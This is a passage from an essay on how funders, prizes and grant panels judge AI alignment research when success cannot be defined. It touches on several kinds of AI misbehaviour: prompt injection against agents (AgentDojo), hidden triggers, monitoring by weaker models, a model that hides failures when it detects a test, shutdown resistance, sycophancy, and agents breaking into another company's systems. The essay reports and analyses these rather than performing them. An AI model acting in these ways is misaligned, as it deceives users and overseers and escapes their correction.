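Sponsors can also pay people to find failures or build tests. The Inverse Scaling Prize, launched in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organizers could measure much of this by running models of different sizes, though reviewers also judged how important and surprising each task was. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks, all of which received the lowest level of prize. In one, a model was told the odds and outcome of a bet and had to say whether the bet had been worth taking. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its outcome.

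Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested the eleven tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computation. Performance kept falling with model size on only four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose on one.

The winners had met the criterion, since the declines were real over the range of sizes the organizers tested. But most of the tasks would have misled someone who wanted early warning of flaws that get worse as models grow. This resembles the extremal effect, and precise measurement didn't prevent it because the sponsors cared about models larger than those they had measured.

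SafeBench, a competition run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety that ended in 2025, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. One of its first prizes went to AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can take control of an AI agent. Another went to Cybench, which tests models on problems from hacking competitions. Both are useful to people who worry about AI, but only AgentDojo gives developers a score to raise. A model that becomes more resistant to AgentDojo's attacks is probably safer, while one that does better on Cybench may be more dangerous.

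A prize for benchmarks also lacks a clear win condition. Instead of deciding whether a system is aligned, the judges have to decide whether a test would reveal that. The checks for construct validity can help, but people start working to raise their scores only after the competition ends, so the judges choose a test before anyone has tried hard to game it.

### The missing billion-dollar question

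In 2022 some funders who focus on humanity's long-term future considered a much larger prize. Holden Karnofsky had tentatively expressed interest, on their behalf, in spending about $1 billion. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, looked into whether to help set up such a contest and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a "Billion Dollar Question".

The study estimated how much work the money might buy by comparison with the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. Its rough guess was that mathematicians had spent 7 million hours on those problems over about twenty years. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract a fortieth as much work, or 175,000 hours. At $1 billion, that comes to about $5,700 an hour, and at $100 million to about $570. Even the higher rate would be acceptable if somebody solved a problem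 worth a billion dollars, so the case for the prize depended on finding such a problem.

The study proposed demanding tests for such a question. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept it, the people it was meant to attract should respond well to it, and the organizers should have revised it after criticism from someone highly sceptical of the idea. Entrants should also know what a winning answer requires. Approval from five alignment researchers would not be enough to persuade outsiders to spend years on it.

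These demands can conflict. One proposed prize would pay for a complete explanation of how an image-recognition network the size of GoogLeNet works. The task is concrete and would suit outside engineers, but someone could complete it without making a more advanced system any safer. The study favoured engineering problems of this kind because earlier prizes had succeeded with them. In a description it quotes, the ideal question is relevant to the hardest parts of alignment, and newcomers can work on it without adopting an unusual worldview. The study acknowledges that such a question may not exist yet.

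Its author spent only about 16 hours on the work, called it very preliminary, and later doubted the comparison with mathematics, where prizes benefit from the problems' existing prestige. Funding for such projects also became scarcer soon after the research. So the missing question is a good reason for caution, but not the only reason nobody went ahead.

### Where success is easier to specify

Four years later, Delaney sorted areas of AI safety by how well a prize would suit them. He thought the most promising was *compute verification*, which means checking what people use AI chips for. A sponsor could write a technical specification for a device that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them, and promise to buy a set number at a set price.

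He put AI control, the study of how to stop a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, between hardware and alignment. A sponsor might ask for a supervisor, built on a weak model, that catches a stronger model's malicious actions at a minimum success rate and within a compute limit. This win condition is precise, but the stronger model would be a model organism with planted misbehaviour, so winning would show success only against that kind of misbehaviour.

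Some interpretability puzzles are suitable for prizes. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition to find a trigger hidden in a model. Delaney warned that a prize for a particular technique could become irrelevant within a year if researchers lose interest in the technique. He considered AI policy poorly suited to prizes because people disagree about what a good policy project looks like.

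He doubted that anyone could describe a solution to alignment itself, or even part of one, in enough detail for a technical prize. He considered an award of perhaps billions of dollars if a diverse panel agreed with high confidence that somebody had solved the problem. But he expected progress to come in many small steps, and a single award at the end would be poorly suited to that.

A reader suggested judging with hindsight instead. Ten juries would judge each year's contributions, one in each of the following ten years, and each jury would award $10 million to whoever had done the most to make things go well. Covering ten years of contributions would cost $1 billion. Later juries would know more about what had turned out to matter, and researchers would find it harder to guess the tastes of jurors who hadn't yet been appointed. But the sponsor would still have to choose the jurors, and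 the prizes would come too late for researchers who needed income while they worked.

Larger prizes may also achieve less than sponsors expect. A commenter on the forum copy of Delaney's essay said that modestly funded book-review contests had been very good at finding talent, while some high-paying essay prizes had produced less impressive work. He thought sponsors should put more effort into finding entrants and giving them quick feedback.

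### A numerical test for general intelligence

The ARC Prize is named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is as poorly defined as alignment but roughly means the ability to handle new problems as broadly as people do.

Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. In 2024 the ARC Prize offered $600,000 to any team that solved 85% of a hidden set within a computing limit and published its method. That December, OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5% on a similar hidden set, but it used far more computing than the contest allowed.

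In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, and he didn't conclude that AGI had arrived. A harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover.

The versions measure different abilities. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that this model scored 97.5% on the first version and 30.16% on the third. When the third version came out, the best model scored about 0.5%, although people could solve every game.

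In September 2026, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the third version. It published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it sees and remembers. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

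The first figure is the right one for comparing models, which is how the foundation uses it, but the second may matter more to someone who wants to know what people can build with Astra. If a prize had promised payment at 85% without naming a harness, the sponsor and OpenAI would each have had a reasonable argument about whether payment was due. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, while the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI.

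Replacing the test each time keeps the organizers from mistaking a high score for the goal, but it also means that no version has served as a win condition for AGI. In his 2024 post, Chollet gave a different standard, writing that people will know AGI has arrived when they can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Like the test for eliciting latent knowledge, in which a strategy stands until somebody finds a counterexample, this standard relies on a search that can fail for lack of imagination.

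But Chollet can check his counterexamples. If ordinary people solve a puzzle and the model doesn't, the model has failed, whatever intelligence turns out to be. People can't check a reporter in the SmartVault this way, because the cases that matter most are the ones they would get wrong.

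## Grants awarded without a win condition

A grant, unlike a prize, lets a funder choose a subject, find people who seem able to work on it, and leave open what a solution would look like. Applicants still have to persuade someone, but they do it with a proposal and their reputation.

### Open Philanthropy's 21 areas

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical research on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months. It named 21 research areas, starred eight that it especially wanted to fund, and marked three for which it would set a high bar. Applicants first sent 300 words. If staff were interested, they asked for a plan and a budget. For small grants, they usually needed only a short video call after that. Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million.

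Open Philanthropy set no success criterion for the programme as a whole. It described its list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and didn't claim these were the most important areas.

The three discouraged areas were more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, and new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Yet in the same call Open Philanthropy wrote that it was far from confident that any existing technique would work on superintelligent systems. It added that the remaining problems seemed to need fundamental research. This implies that at least the last of the three areas is important. The high bar may still be sensible, because reviewers find it hard to tell good work of this kind from bad. But Open Philanthropy also advised anyone considering several areas to avoid the discouraged ones, so a researcher who could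 do either kind of work had a reason to choose the kind that was easier to judge.

In a longer guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) gave eligibility criteria and sample projects for the areas. Some criteria come close to a win condition for a small problem. One area was *unlearning*, or making a model forget dangerous information. To test an unlearning method, researchers give an adversary full access to the model and some of the removed facts. The method fails if the adversary recovers the rest by any means. A method that passes has solved a definite problem, though how much this helps with alignment is a matter of opinion.

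### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with partners including Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute lists five criteria for reviewers, without weights: whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver.

Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with an assigned research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the revised proposals, and each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria.

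The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the second stage and 60 received grants. Total funding had grown from £15 million to £27 million. The institute rejected roughly 700 applicants on the basis of a short first-stage form and only 41 at the second stage. The form allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on what the project would deliver and 200 on the budget, and asked for the team's five most relevant earlier outputs.

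The funded projects are hard to compare. In one, economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. In another, researchers at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict. A panel can judge the first as economics and the second as physics, but it has no common scale for how much each contributes to alignment.

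The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, and at the end its staff compare the final report with the agreed outcomes. Staff can then see whether researchers did what they promised, but the economists could deliver every promised model without making any AI system safer. A researcher who finds in the second month that her question was badly posed may have learned something valuable, but she still has to explain why she missed her milestones. Applicants who foresee this will promise only what they are sure they can deliver.

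### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences accepts proposals that don't exactly match any question in its 2026 agenda, if they serve the same scientific purpose. It says staff and outside reviewers judge proposals "holistically", considering fit with the agenda, scientific quality, and whether there is a plausible argument that the work would meaningfully reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems.

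Granted, a website that lists funding opportunities, reproduces some common reasons for rejecting proposals. One is proposing a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the right thing and would keep doing so under optimization pressure. Another is failing to state what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed. An applicant can answer both without defining alignment, and a reviewer can later compare the answers with what happened.

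Schmidt Sciences wants applicants to think about Goodhart effects in their own benchmarks. But its reviewers' judgment of what counts as a "plausible argument" is also a proxy, and a good writer can connect almost any machine-learning project to a catastrophe in a paragraph.

### Learning what looks fundable

Applicants want to know what reviewers care about most. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes a webinar question about which of the five criteria tended to be "most decisive". Other applicants asked whether the institute preferred theory or experiments, and whether a larger budget would hurt their chances.

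Commercial advisers also offer answers. One of them, Granted, published advice on how to "position" a project for the second round, and told readers that the first had favoured concrete, measurable advances over purely theoretical work. The UK AI Security Institute's own announcement gives little support for this, since it names mathematics, learning theory and economics among the funded fields. The institute had planned to open the second round in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. Anyone who followed the advice may have reshaped a project to suit a preference the reviewers didn't have.

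Honest guidance has a similar effect. Sample projects show a newcomer what a funder means by "control evaluation" and what a successful application might look like. A research sponsor can improve a weak plan, but once every shortlisted applicant has had help, a clear plan is weaker evidence that the applicant thinks clearly. This is the causal effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's list of mechanisms. The help may still be worth giving if it improves the research itself.

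### Prestige as a proxy

When reviewers can't tell whether research brings a field closer to its goal, they can ask what respected people think of the researcher. In a small field, prestige then easily becomes the proxy. A young researcher who joins a well-known agenda will soon have colleagues who understand and praise her work. If she starts her own, her work may be hard to explain for the first two years.

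Someone who has done careful experiments before will probably do so again, so a panel that ignored reputation would fund more failures. But reviewers who get their opinions from the same people also share their mistakes.

Suppose that true value has a variance of 1 and each reviewer's error has a variance of 4, as in the earlier example of a foundation judging a new field. If one reviewer gives a project 3, its expected value is 0.6. If five reviewers with independent errors give it an average of 3, its expected value is about 1.7. Now suppose that three quarters of each reviewer's error variance comes from opinions they all picked up from the same few senior researchers. Averaging reduces only the other quarter, so the expected value is about 0.7, and the foundation learns little more from five reviews than it would from one.

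A funder's own grants can also raise a researcher's prestige. A grant pays for papers, assistants and trips to conferences, all of which make the researcher look stronger in the next round. If the funder then sees that its grant holders are well regarded, it may take this as a sign that it chose well.

Funders try to recruit applicants from outside the field's usual circle. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications from people who had barely thought about its topics, and the Alignment Project received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Wide recruitment helps most when the review panel includes people who would recognize good work from outside that circle.

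### Would a scoring rubric help?

A rubric lists criteria, gives each a number of points, and explains what an applicant must show to earn them. In 2025 a rejected applicant who had run an AI policy group criticized the major AI safety funders for making most of their governance grants without one. He argued that reviewers who don't write down their reasons can favour familiar kinds of work without noticing, and that applicants can't plan properly if they don't know the standard. With a rubric, reviewers could still overrule the points if they explained why.

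Some funders publish criteria. *Announcing Open Philanthropy’s AI governance and policy RFP* lists an applicant's theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, along with the project's risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Applicants can't tell from a list alone how far a good track record can make up for a high cost.

A numerical score doesn't require a rubric. The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk, describes its scoring in *Our grantmaking process*. One reviewer scores an application from −5 to +5, and other managers may then add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. Two managers can both give a 3 for unrelated reasons, and the average won't show that their reasons differed.

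One grantmaker objected that applicants would game explicit targets. An advocacy group paid per meeting with politicians' offices could hold many meetings that achieve nothing. The critic replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings. He pointed to restaurant inspections, where the checklist works because the easiest way to appear clean is to clean the kitchen.

This reply works for kitchens, where people agree about what clean means. A rubric for alignment research would have to give points for things like publications, clear milestones or a convincing story about impact, and an applicant can improve each of these without doing better research. However, this objection applies mainly to rubrics that applicants can see. If a funder keeps the rubric private, reviewers still benefit from having to explain their scores, and can discover that they disagree.

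### Would monitoring help?

In August 2026, an adviser to donors argued that donors estimate what a grant might achieve but rarely check what it achieved, especially in AI governance. In his example, a charity announced that it had made 20 policy recommendations, but didn't admit until asked that only a fifth of them had been even partly adopted.

He proposed that the donor and charity agree on a few written targets before the grant is paid. The charity gives each target a probability, and both sides review the results once a year. He estimated that this would take the charity about half a day. Both critics have a stake, since one had lost his funding and the other sells this kind of advice, but their proposals can be judged on their merits.

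A common objection is that reports burden researchers and nobody reads them. Half a day a year is a small burden, though ten funders with ten different forms would make it larger. More seriously, charities can also game forecasts. Suppose a donor scores each forecast by the square of its error, so that lower is better. If both forecasts are honest, a group that gives a safe target a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.0475, while one that gives an ambitious target a 20% chance has an expected score of 0.16. Honesty gives the best expected score on any one target, but choosing a safe target improves the score more. The adviser's answer is to look closely at targets that seem too easy, which again relies on someone's judgement.

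Monitoring an alignment research grant can establish whether the experiment took place, whether the team released its data, and whether the method beat the alternatives on a test the team hadn't seen. These checks catch abandoned projects and inflated claims, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two completed projects mattered more.

### Ten proposals and one panel

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses several ways to make a measure harder to game. These can help a research funder, for example when a panel has money for three of ten proposals and gives each up to 10 points for the team's track record, the plan and the idea.

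| Proposal | Track record | Plan | Idea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 5 | 21 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| E | 6 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| F | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| G | 7 | 5 | 4 | 16 |
| H | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| I | 6 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| J | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 |

**Diversification** means using several measures, so that an applicant gains less by focusing on one and neglecting everything else. The panel would fund A, B and C if it used track record alone, but it funds C, D and E when it uses the total. Diversification also makes more work for reviewers, and each added measure gives applicants a new way to cheat.

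Manheim also warns that more measures don't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. If reviewers give B an extra point for both plan and idea because they admire its leader, B's total rises to 22 and it wins a grant. The panel could prevent this by having someone score the ideas without seeing the names, though in a small field the reviewer may guess them. Funders can easily diversify their measures, including across organizations. Members of the Alignment Project's coalition don't have to agree on one definition of good alignment research if each scores by its own criteria, but this helps only if they don't all consult the same advisers.

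If a funder keeps its measure or weights secret, applicants have to aim at what they think the funder wants. Manheim notes that this requires them to understand the goal independently of the measure, which is hard when nobody has defined the goal. Each list of winners also gives applicants evidence about the weights. People who know the panel socially learn the weights sooner than outsiders do, so secrecy can increase the advantage of prestigious applicants. Public funders also owe applicants an explanation of how they spend public money. A reasonable compromise is to publish the criteria, keep the exact weights private, and change the weights between rounds.

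**Randomization** makes part of the reward depend on chance. Suppose the panel announces that one criterion, drawn after the deadline, will count double:

- If it draws track record, B, C and D win.
- If it draws the plan, C, D and E win.
- If it draws the idea, D, E and F win.

Only D is safe in every case. Suppose an applicant can hire a consultant who adds 2 points to the plan without improving the research. If she knew the plan would count double, this would add 4 points out of a possible 40. With the draw it adds about 2.7 on average, which is the same share of the maximum as the 2 points out of 30 she would gain under fixed equal weights. The draw removes the advantage of knowing which criterion matters most, but on average it rewards polish as much as equal weights would. Applicants may also find the draw unfair, as F surely would if the panel drew track record.

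The panel could instead set a minimum and draw lots among the proposals that reach it. This combines randomization with what Manheim calls limiting maximization. If a proposal needs at least 6 for its plan and 5 for its idea, C, D, E, F and H qualify, and each has a 60% chance of a grant. More polish would no longer improve their chances. The average total of the winners falls from 21.3 to an expected 20.2, but if only a fifth of the difference in scores reflects real differences in value, the expected loss in value is about 0.2 points. Proposals I and J meet the minimum for the idea but miss the minimum for the plan by two points and one point respectively, so their applicants now have a strong reason to hire the consultant. Manheim similarly warns about limits that turn into targets.

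A lottery also gives the funder a fair comparison group in the qualified proposals that lost the draw, so over many rounds the funder could find out what its grants changed. It would still have to choose what to compare, and with five proposals a year it would need a long time to learn anything.

**Fixing criteria afterwards** means the panel leaves some decisions until it has seen the applications. Suppose it finds that several plans closely copy a sample project from the panel's guide, so it drops the plan score for everyone. The winners are then C, D and F. E loses its place, although its excellent plan may have been original. Manheim recommends restricting such changes to part of the measure, announcing the possibility beforehand, and leaving the decision to someone not directly involved. Otherwise a panel could change the rules to favor its friends. With those limits, a funder could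 use the method, especially for grant renewals, because by then it knows more about which questions turned out to matter.

Manheim suggests that the panel imagine how people would game these rules before it adopts any of them. Someone could try to write a worthless proposal that earns 30 points. If this takes only an afternoon, the panel should change the rubric, but it shouldn't add a rule for every trick, because detailed rules can also prevent good researchers from working in the way that suits them.

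When people's goals conflict, Manheim recommends that they discuss them and compromise, because incoherent measures built on incompatible goals are often worse than none. When people understand a system poorly, he suggests using measurements as warnings and keeping them separate from rewards. For example, a funder could collect milestone reports, call a researcher who misses several milestones in a row, and promise not to count the misses when deciding on her next grant. If she believed the promise, she would have less reason to choose easy milestones.

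## When muddling through is unavoidable

*Muddling through* means deciding by small, revisable steps and by comparing cases, without a full definition of the goal. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of “Muddling Through”* (1959) that public officials do most of their work this way and are usually right to. A funder is already muddling through if it adjusts its criteria between rounds, sees what happens before adjusting them again, and calls researchers who miss several milestones.

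### Lindblom's two methods

Lindblom imagined an official who has to set a policy on inflation. According to the theories of the time, he should first list everything he values, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the safety of small savings, and rank these values by importance. He should then work out how well every possible policy would serve them and choose the best. Lindblom called this the *root* method because it starts from the foundations each time. He thought nobody could follow it on a complicated question, because officials have too little time and information, and neither they nor the public have a settled ranking of values.

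In the *branch* method, the official takes steady prices as his main aim, keeps one or two others in mind, and compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. He chooses one, expects it to achieve only part of what he hopes, and compares again when he sees the results.

According to *“Muddling Through”?*, the University of Utah's course notes on the article, an official who uses the branch method doesn't settle his ends before he looks for means. Suppose an education ministry is choosing between two timetables that differ only in whether one hour a week goes to reading or science. The ministry only has to decide which use of that hour it prefers, given how much of each subject the pupils already get. It can do that without defining a good education or deciding how much it values reading in general.

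Under the root method, a good policy is the best means to an agreed end, but under the branch method it is usually enough that different people agree on the policy itself. In one of Lindblom's examples, American liberals wanted to extend old-age insurance because they favoured welfare programmes, while conservatives wanted to extend it because it would weaken union demands for private pensions. Similarly, two AI researchers who define alignment differently can agree that a company shouldn't release a model that deletes its users' files.

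An official using the branch method deliberately ignores many possible policies, some important consequences, and some of the values at stake. *Assessing incrementalism* describes Lindblom's defence, which is that every important interest has a watchdog. If one official overlooks a group, the group will complain to another official, and the government can correct the policy in a later round. But a value without a watchdog is in much the same position as a feature that a proxy leaves out.

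### Wicked problems

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber explained why some problems resist the root method. They called these *wicked problems* and contrasted them with tame ones, such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves.

A wicked problem has no definitive statement. Someone who defines poverty as a lack of income will look for answers in wages and benefits, while someone who traces it to poor schooling will look elsewhere. People therefore settle what the problem is only as they decide what to do about it. It also has no rule for when to stop, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, whereas a chess player knows when she has found checkmate.

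Rittel and Webber listed ten features in all. Technical alignment has some of them more clearly than others:

| Feature of a wicked problem | Does technical alignment have it? |
|---|---|
| No definitive statement | Yes. Researchers disagree about what solving it would mean. |
| No rule for when to stop | Yes, in practice. A release date or a budget usually ends the testing. |
| Answers are better or worse, never true or false | Partly. A theorem about shutdown is true or false, but its usefulness is a matter of degree. |
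| No immediate or final test of a solution | Partly. Auditors can check for planted flaws, but other flaws may appear years later. |
| No free trial and error | It depends on the system. Researchers can retrain a small model in half an hour, but they may not get a second attempt with a very powerful one. |
| Every case is essentially unique | Doubtful. Some training methods developed on small models also worked on larger ones. |

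*Wicked* is therefore a better description of alignment as a whole than of its parts. Muddling through depends on trial and error, so that row of the table matters most. Rittel and Webber didn't think small steps were always safe, even where they were possible. Computerizing an office, for example, makes its present procedures cheaper but can make the office harder to reorganize later. Likewise, a developer who adds a filter to block a model's worst answers may feel less need to find out why the model produces them.

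The post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* argues that alignment isn't the kind of thing anyone could solve. It compares alignment to marriage, child-rearing and peace between nations, which people have to keep working at rather than solve once. The post gives two main reasons. The first is that the groups an AI system could serve, such as its user, its developer, the developer's shareholders or the majority of citizens, want different things. The second is that the system, the people and their circumstances will keep changing.

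The conflict between groups is mostly about whose intentions should count, a political question that technical alignment sets aside. The argument from change is harder to avoid, because a company that retrains its model every few months has a new system to check each time. Still, work that never ends can include problems that people solve permanently, as when doctors eradicated smallpox even though public health needs constant effort.

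A commenter on the post replies that someone who built a system good at managing, maintaining and negotiating could fairly claim to have a solution. That would give "solution" a clear meaning, but people would still need a way to check that the system was good at these things before relying on it.

### An argument for unavoidability

The case that people have to muddle through on alignment has three premises and a conclusion:

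1. Researchers have no definition of success that they all accept.
2. Developers, funders and governments have to make decisions before anyone finds one.
3. They can't trust any available proxy under strong optimization.
4. So they have to proceed by judgement and small corrections.

The lack of a definition may be temporary, as it was in cryptography, and people can already state some requirements exactly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training its most advanced models without live internet access as the responsible approach, and engineers can test whether a model can get online. Decisions about such requirements don't need much muddling through. But a model can stay offline throughout training and still learn to deceive its users, so these requirements don't replace the missing definition.

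A more direct reply to the claim that decisions can't wait is that AI companies could slow down, as OpenAI did in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

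These delays show that some of the deadlines were the company's own choice. But the delays were very short compared with the time a definition may take. About seventy years passed between the Royal Society's committee on boiling points and Kelvin's concept of temperature. A company that waits alone may also fall behind its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before they continue. The proposal does not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer would pass each check. A pause needs a criterion for ending, so the people who slow down still have to decide without a definition, though they get longer to observe the effects of each step.

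The claim about proxies is also weaker than it looks. If a proxy's extreme errors are rare enough, optimizing it heavily keeps improving the real outcome, and ARC is looking for estimates that would hold for any network. But people can seldom tell beforehand which kind of errors a proxy has. The claim also covers only strong optimization. An auditor who keeps a benchmark out of training and investigates when the score falls can still learn a lot from it. People who muddle through also need proxies, but they use them mainly as warnings.

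Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Someone without a definition or a reliable proxy could make one bold decision by judgement, or decide not to build the system. Lindblom preferred small steps because officials can predict their results from similar past steps, and can usually correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. His reasons apply to AI only if developers notice their mistakes and can reverse them.

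### Neth's three remedies

Neth examines the same difficulty using decision theory. He sets out when a proxy does harm, then considers three ways to avoid that harm and finds serious problems with each.

One option is to keep one's preferences consistent without writing down a measure of value. For example, a consistent person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of this kind acts as if maximizing some measure of value, so nobody has to construct the measure. But the rules allow almost any measure. A minister who cares only about test scores can be consistent, and Neth points out that an AI system that kills everyone can be too. Asking the system to learn people's preferences doesn't help much, because under suitable assumptions this is the same task as learning their measure of value.

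Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose model of omitted features Neth builds on, proved that this can work. Their method uses each feature's *sensitivity*, roughly how much true value would rise if the feature received a little more of the budget. At any moment the proxy covers only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the machine holds the others constant, so it can only move resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

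Their content platform, where the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100, shows how this works. A feature that is already high uses up more of the budget for each further unit, so the lowest feature has the highest sensitivity. Suppose the platform starts with a lot of revenue and little well-being:

| Step | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
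| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Trade revenue for well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Trade revenue for diversity | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Trade well-being for engagement quality | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Three changes of proxy bring the platform to the best possible state. But to choose the first trade, the designers had to know that well-being was low and how much it added to true value. They had left well-being out of the original proxy because it was hard to measure. If they could measure it well enough to use this method, they would hardly need a proxy. Watching several proxies at once is easier, but they may all omit the same feature.

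Neth calls the remaining remedy "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and start to optimize it. If things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and begin again. They need to know only whether true value is going up or down, and don't have to measure every feature or say how good the present state is. This is much less than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method requires, but chill optimization also promises less. People may never reach the best state, and they may end up slightly worse off than when they started, because the first step could be harmful.

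This is close to Lindblom's branch method. The education ministry doesn't know what an ideal school is, but it may be able to tell that this year's pupils read worse than last year's.

### Stopping in time

Chill optimization still depends on people being able to tell better from worse, see errors, and stop. Neth warns that the effects of optimizing a proxy may be delayed, and his example of happiness and beauty can show how much harm a delay does.

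Suppose the world starts with 3 of each feature, for a true value of 6, and a machine raises happiness by 0.1 a month. It cuts beauty only when it has to. True value rises for about six months to almost 6.6, then falls. If people notice the fall within a month, they stop at about 6.5. If they notice after three months, they stop at about 6.3. If they notice after six months, true value has fallen to about 5.0, well below where it started.

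Suppose the machine works at half the speed but people still need six months to notice. They stop at about 6.3, just as they would at full speed with a three-month delay. A developer who can't detect the effects of a change sooner can get some of the same benefit by making changes more slowly. This is a better argument for slowing down than the hope that someone will find a definition during a pause.

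People may also see a decline and misjudge its cause. A department's research might get worse in the year after it starts counting papers, but two of its best scientists might also have left that year. Neth notes that his model leaves out such outside causes, and that they make a failing proxy harder to recognize. They can also hide the failure, for example if the department hires a brilliant new scientist.

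Governments sometimes have legal or institutional reasons to keep pursuing a target after it starts doing harm. With AI, the plan assumes that a system will let people switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though nobody knows how much of this is role-play. He thinks it is arguably still easier to make systems accept shutdown than to construct the right proxy for every situation.

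Correction worked, for example, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o for flattering its users. According to *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, positive feedback from users had helped make the model sycophantic, and many users rated it highly. The proxy, user approval, therefore did not reveal the problem. But flattery is easy to recognize in a conversation, and OpenAI could restore an earlier version. The company and its critics could see that the model had got worse without agreeing on a definition of alignment.

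But suppose a failure is hidden because the model has learned to behave well whenever it detects a test. With each round of training, the developers see fewer lies and attempts to cheat, so they conclude that things are getting better and carry on. Taking smaller steps wouldn't help, because they would judge every step by the same misleading evidence. They would need evidence the model can't manipulate. Tools for reading a model's internal signals might provide it, but they have so far given mixed results.

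Irreversible failures raise another problem. Rittel and Webber observed that nobody can build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Suppose developers take a hundred small steps, each with a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. If what they learn at each step lowers the risk of the next by a twentieth, the total falls to about 18%, still far too high for a catastrophe. They have to learn from near misses and minor faults, since a disaster would end the process. Without such warnings, dividing a dangerous change into small steps makes it look more cautious than it is.

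### Lindblom's critics

Critics of Lindblom raised similar doubts about public policy long before anyone applied them to AI. Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist, argued in *Muddling Through: “Science” or Inertia?* (1964) that small changes are enough only if present policies are already fairly satisfactory, and both the problems and the available means of dealing with them stay much the same. Where these conditions don't hold, he thought Lindblom's article would mainly give officials an excuse for inertia.

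AI development meets these conditions poorly. Even if today's safety methods work well enough on today's models, the problems and the means both change quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, went from almost nothing to well over half in six months. Such a jump makes last year's experience a less reliable guide than it was for Lindblom's inflation official, though a jump on one test doesn't prove that new kinds of failure will arrive as suddenly.

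The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) that a series of small decisions can drift, and that bargaining between groups favours whoever is already powerful. He proposed combining methods, so that governments make a few fundamental decisions after a broad review and then make small adjustments within them. He compared this to a weather satellite with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky without much detail and another that looks closely at the places where the first has found something.

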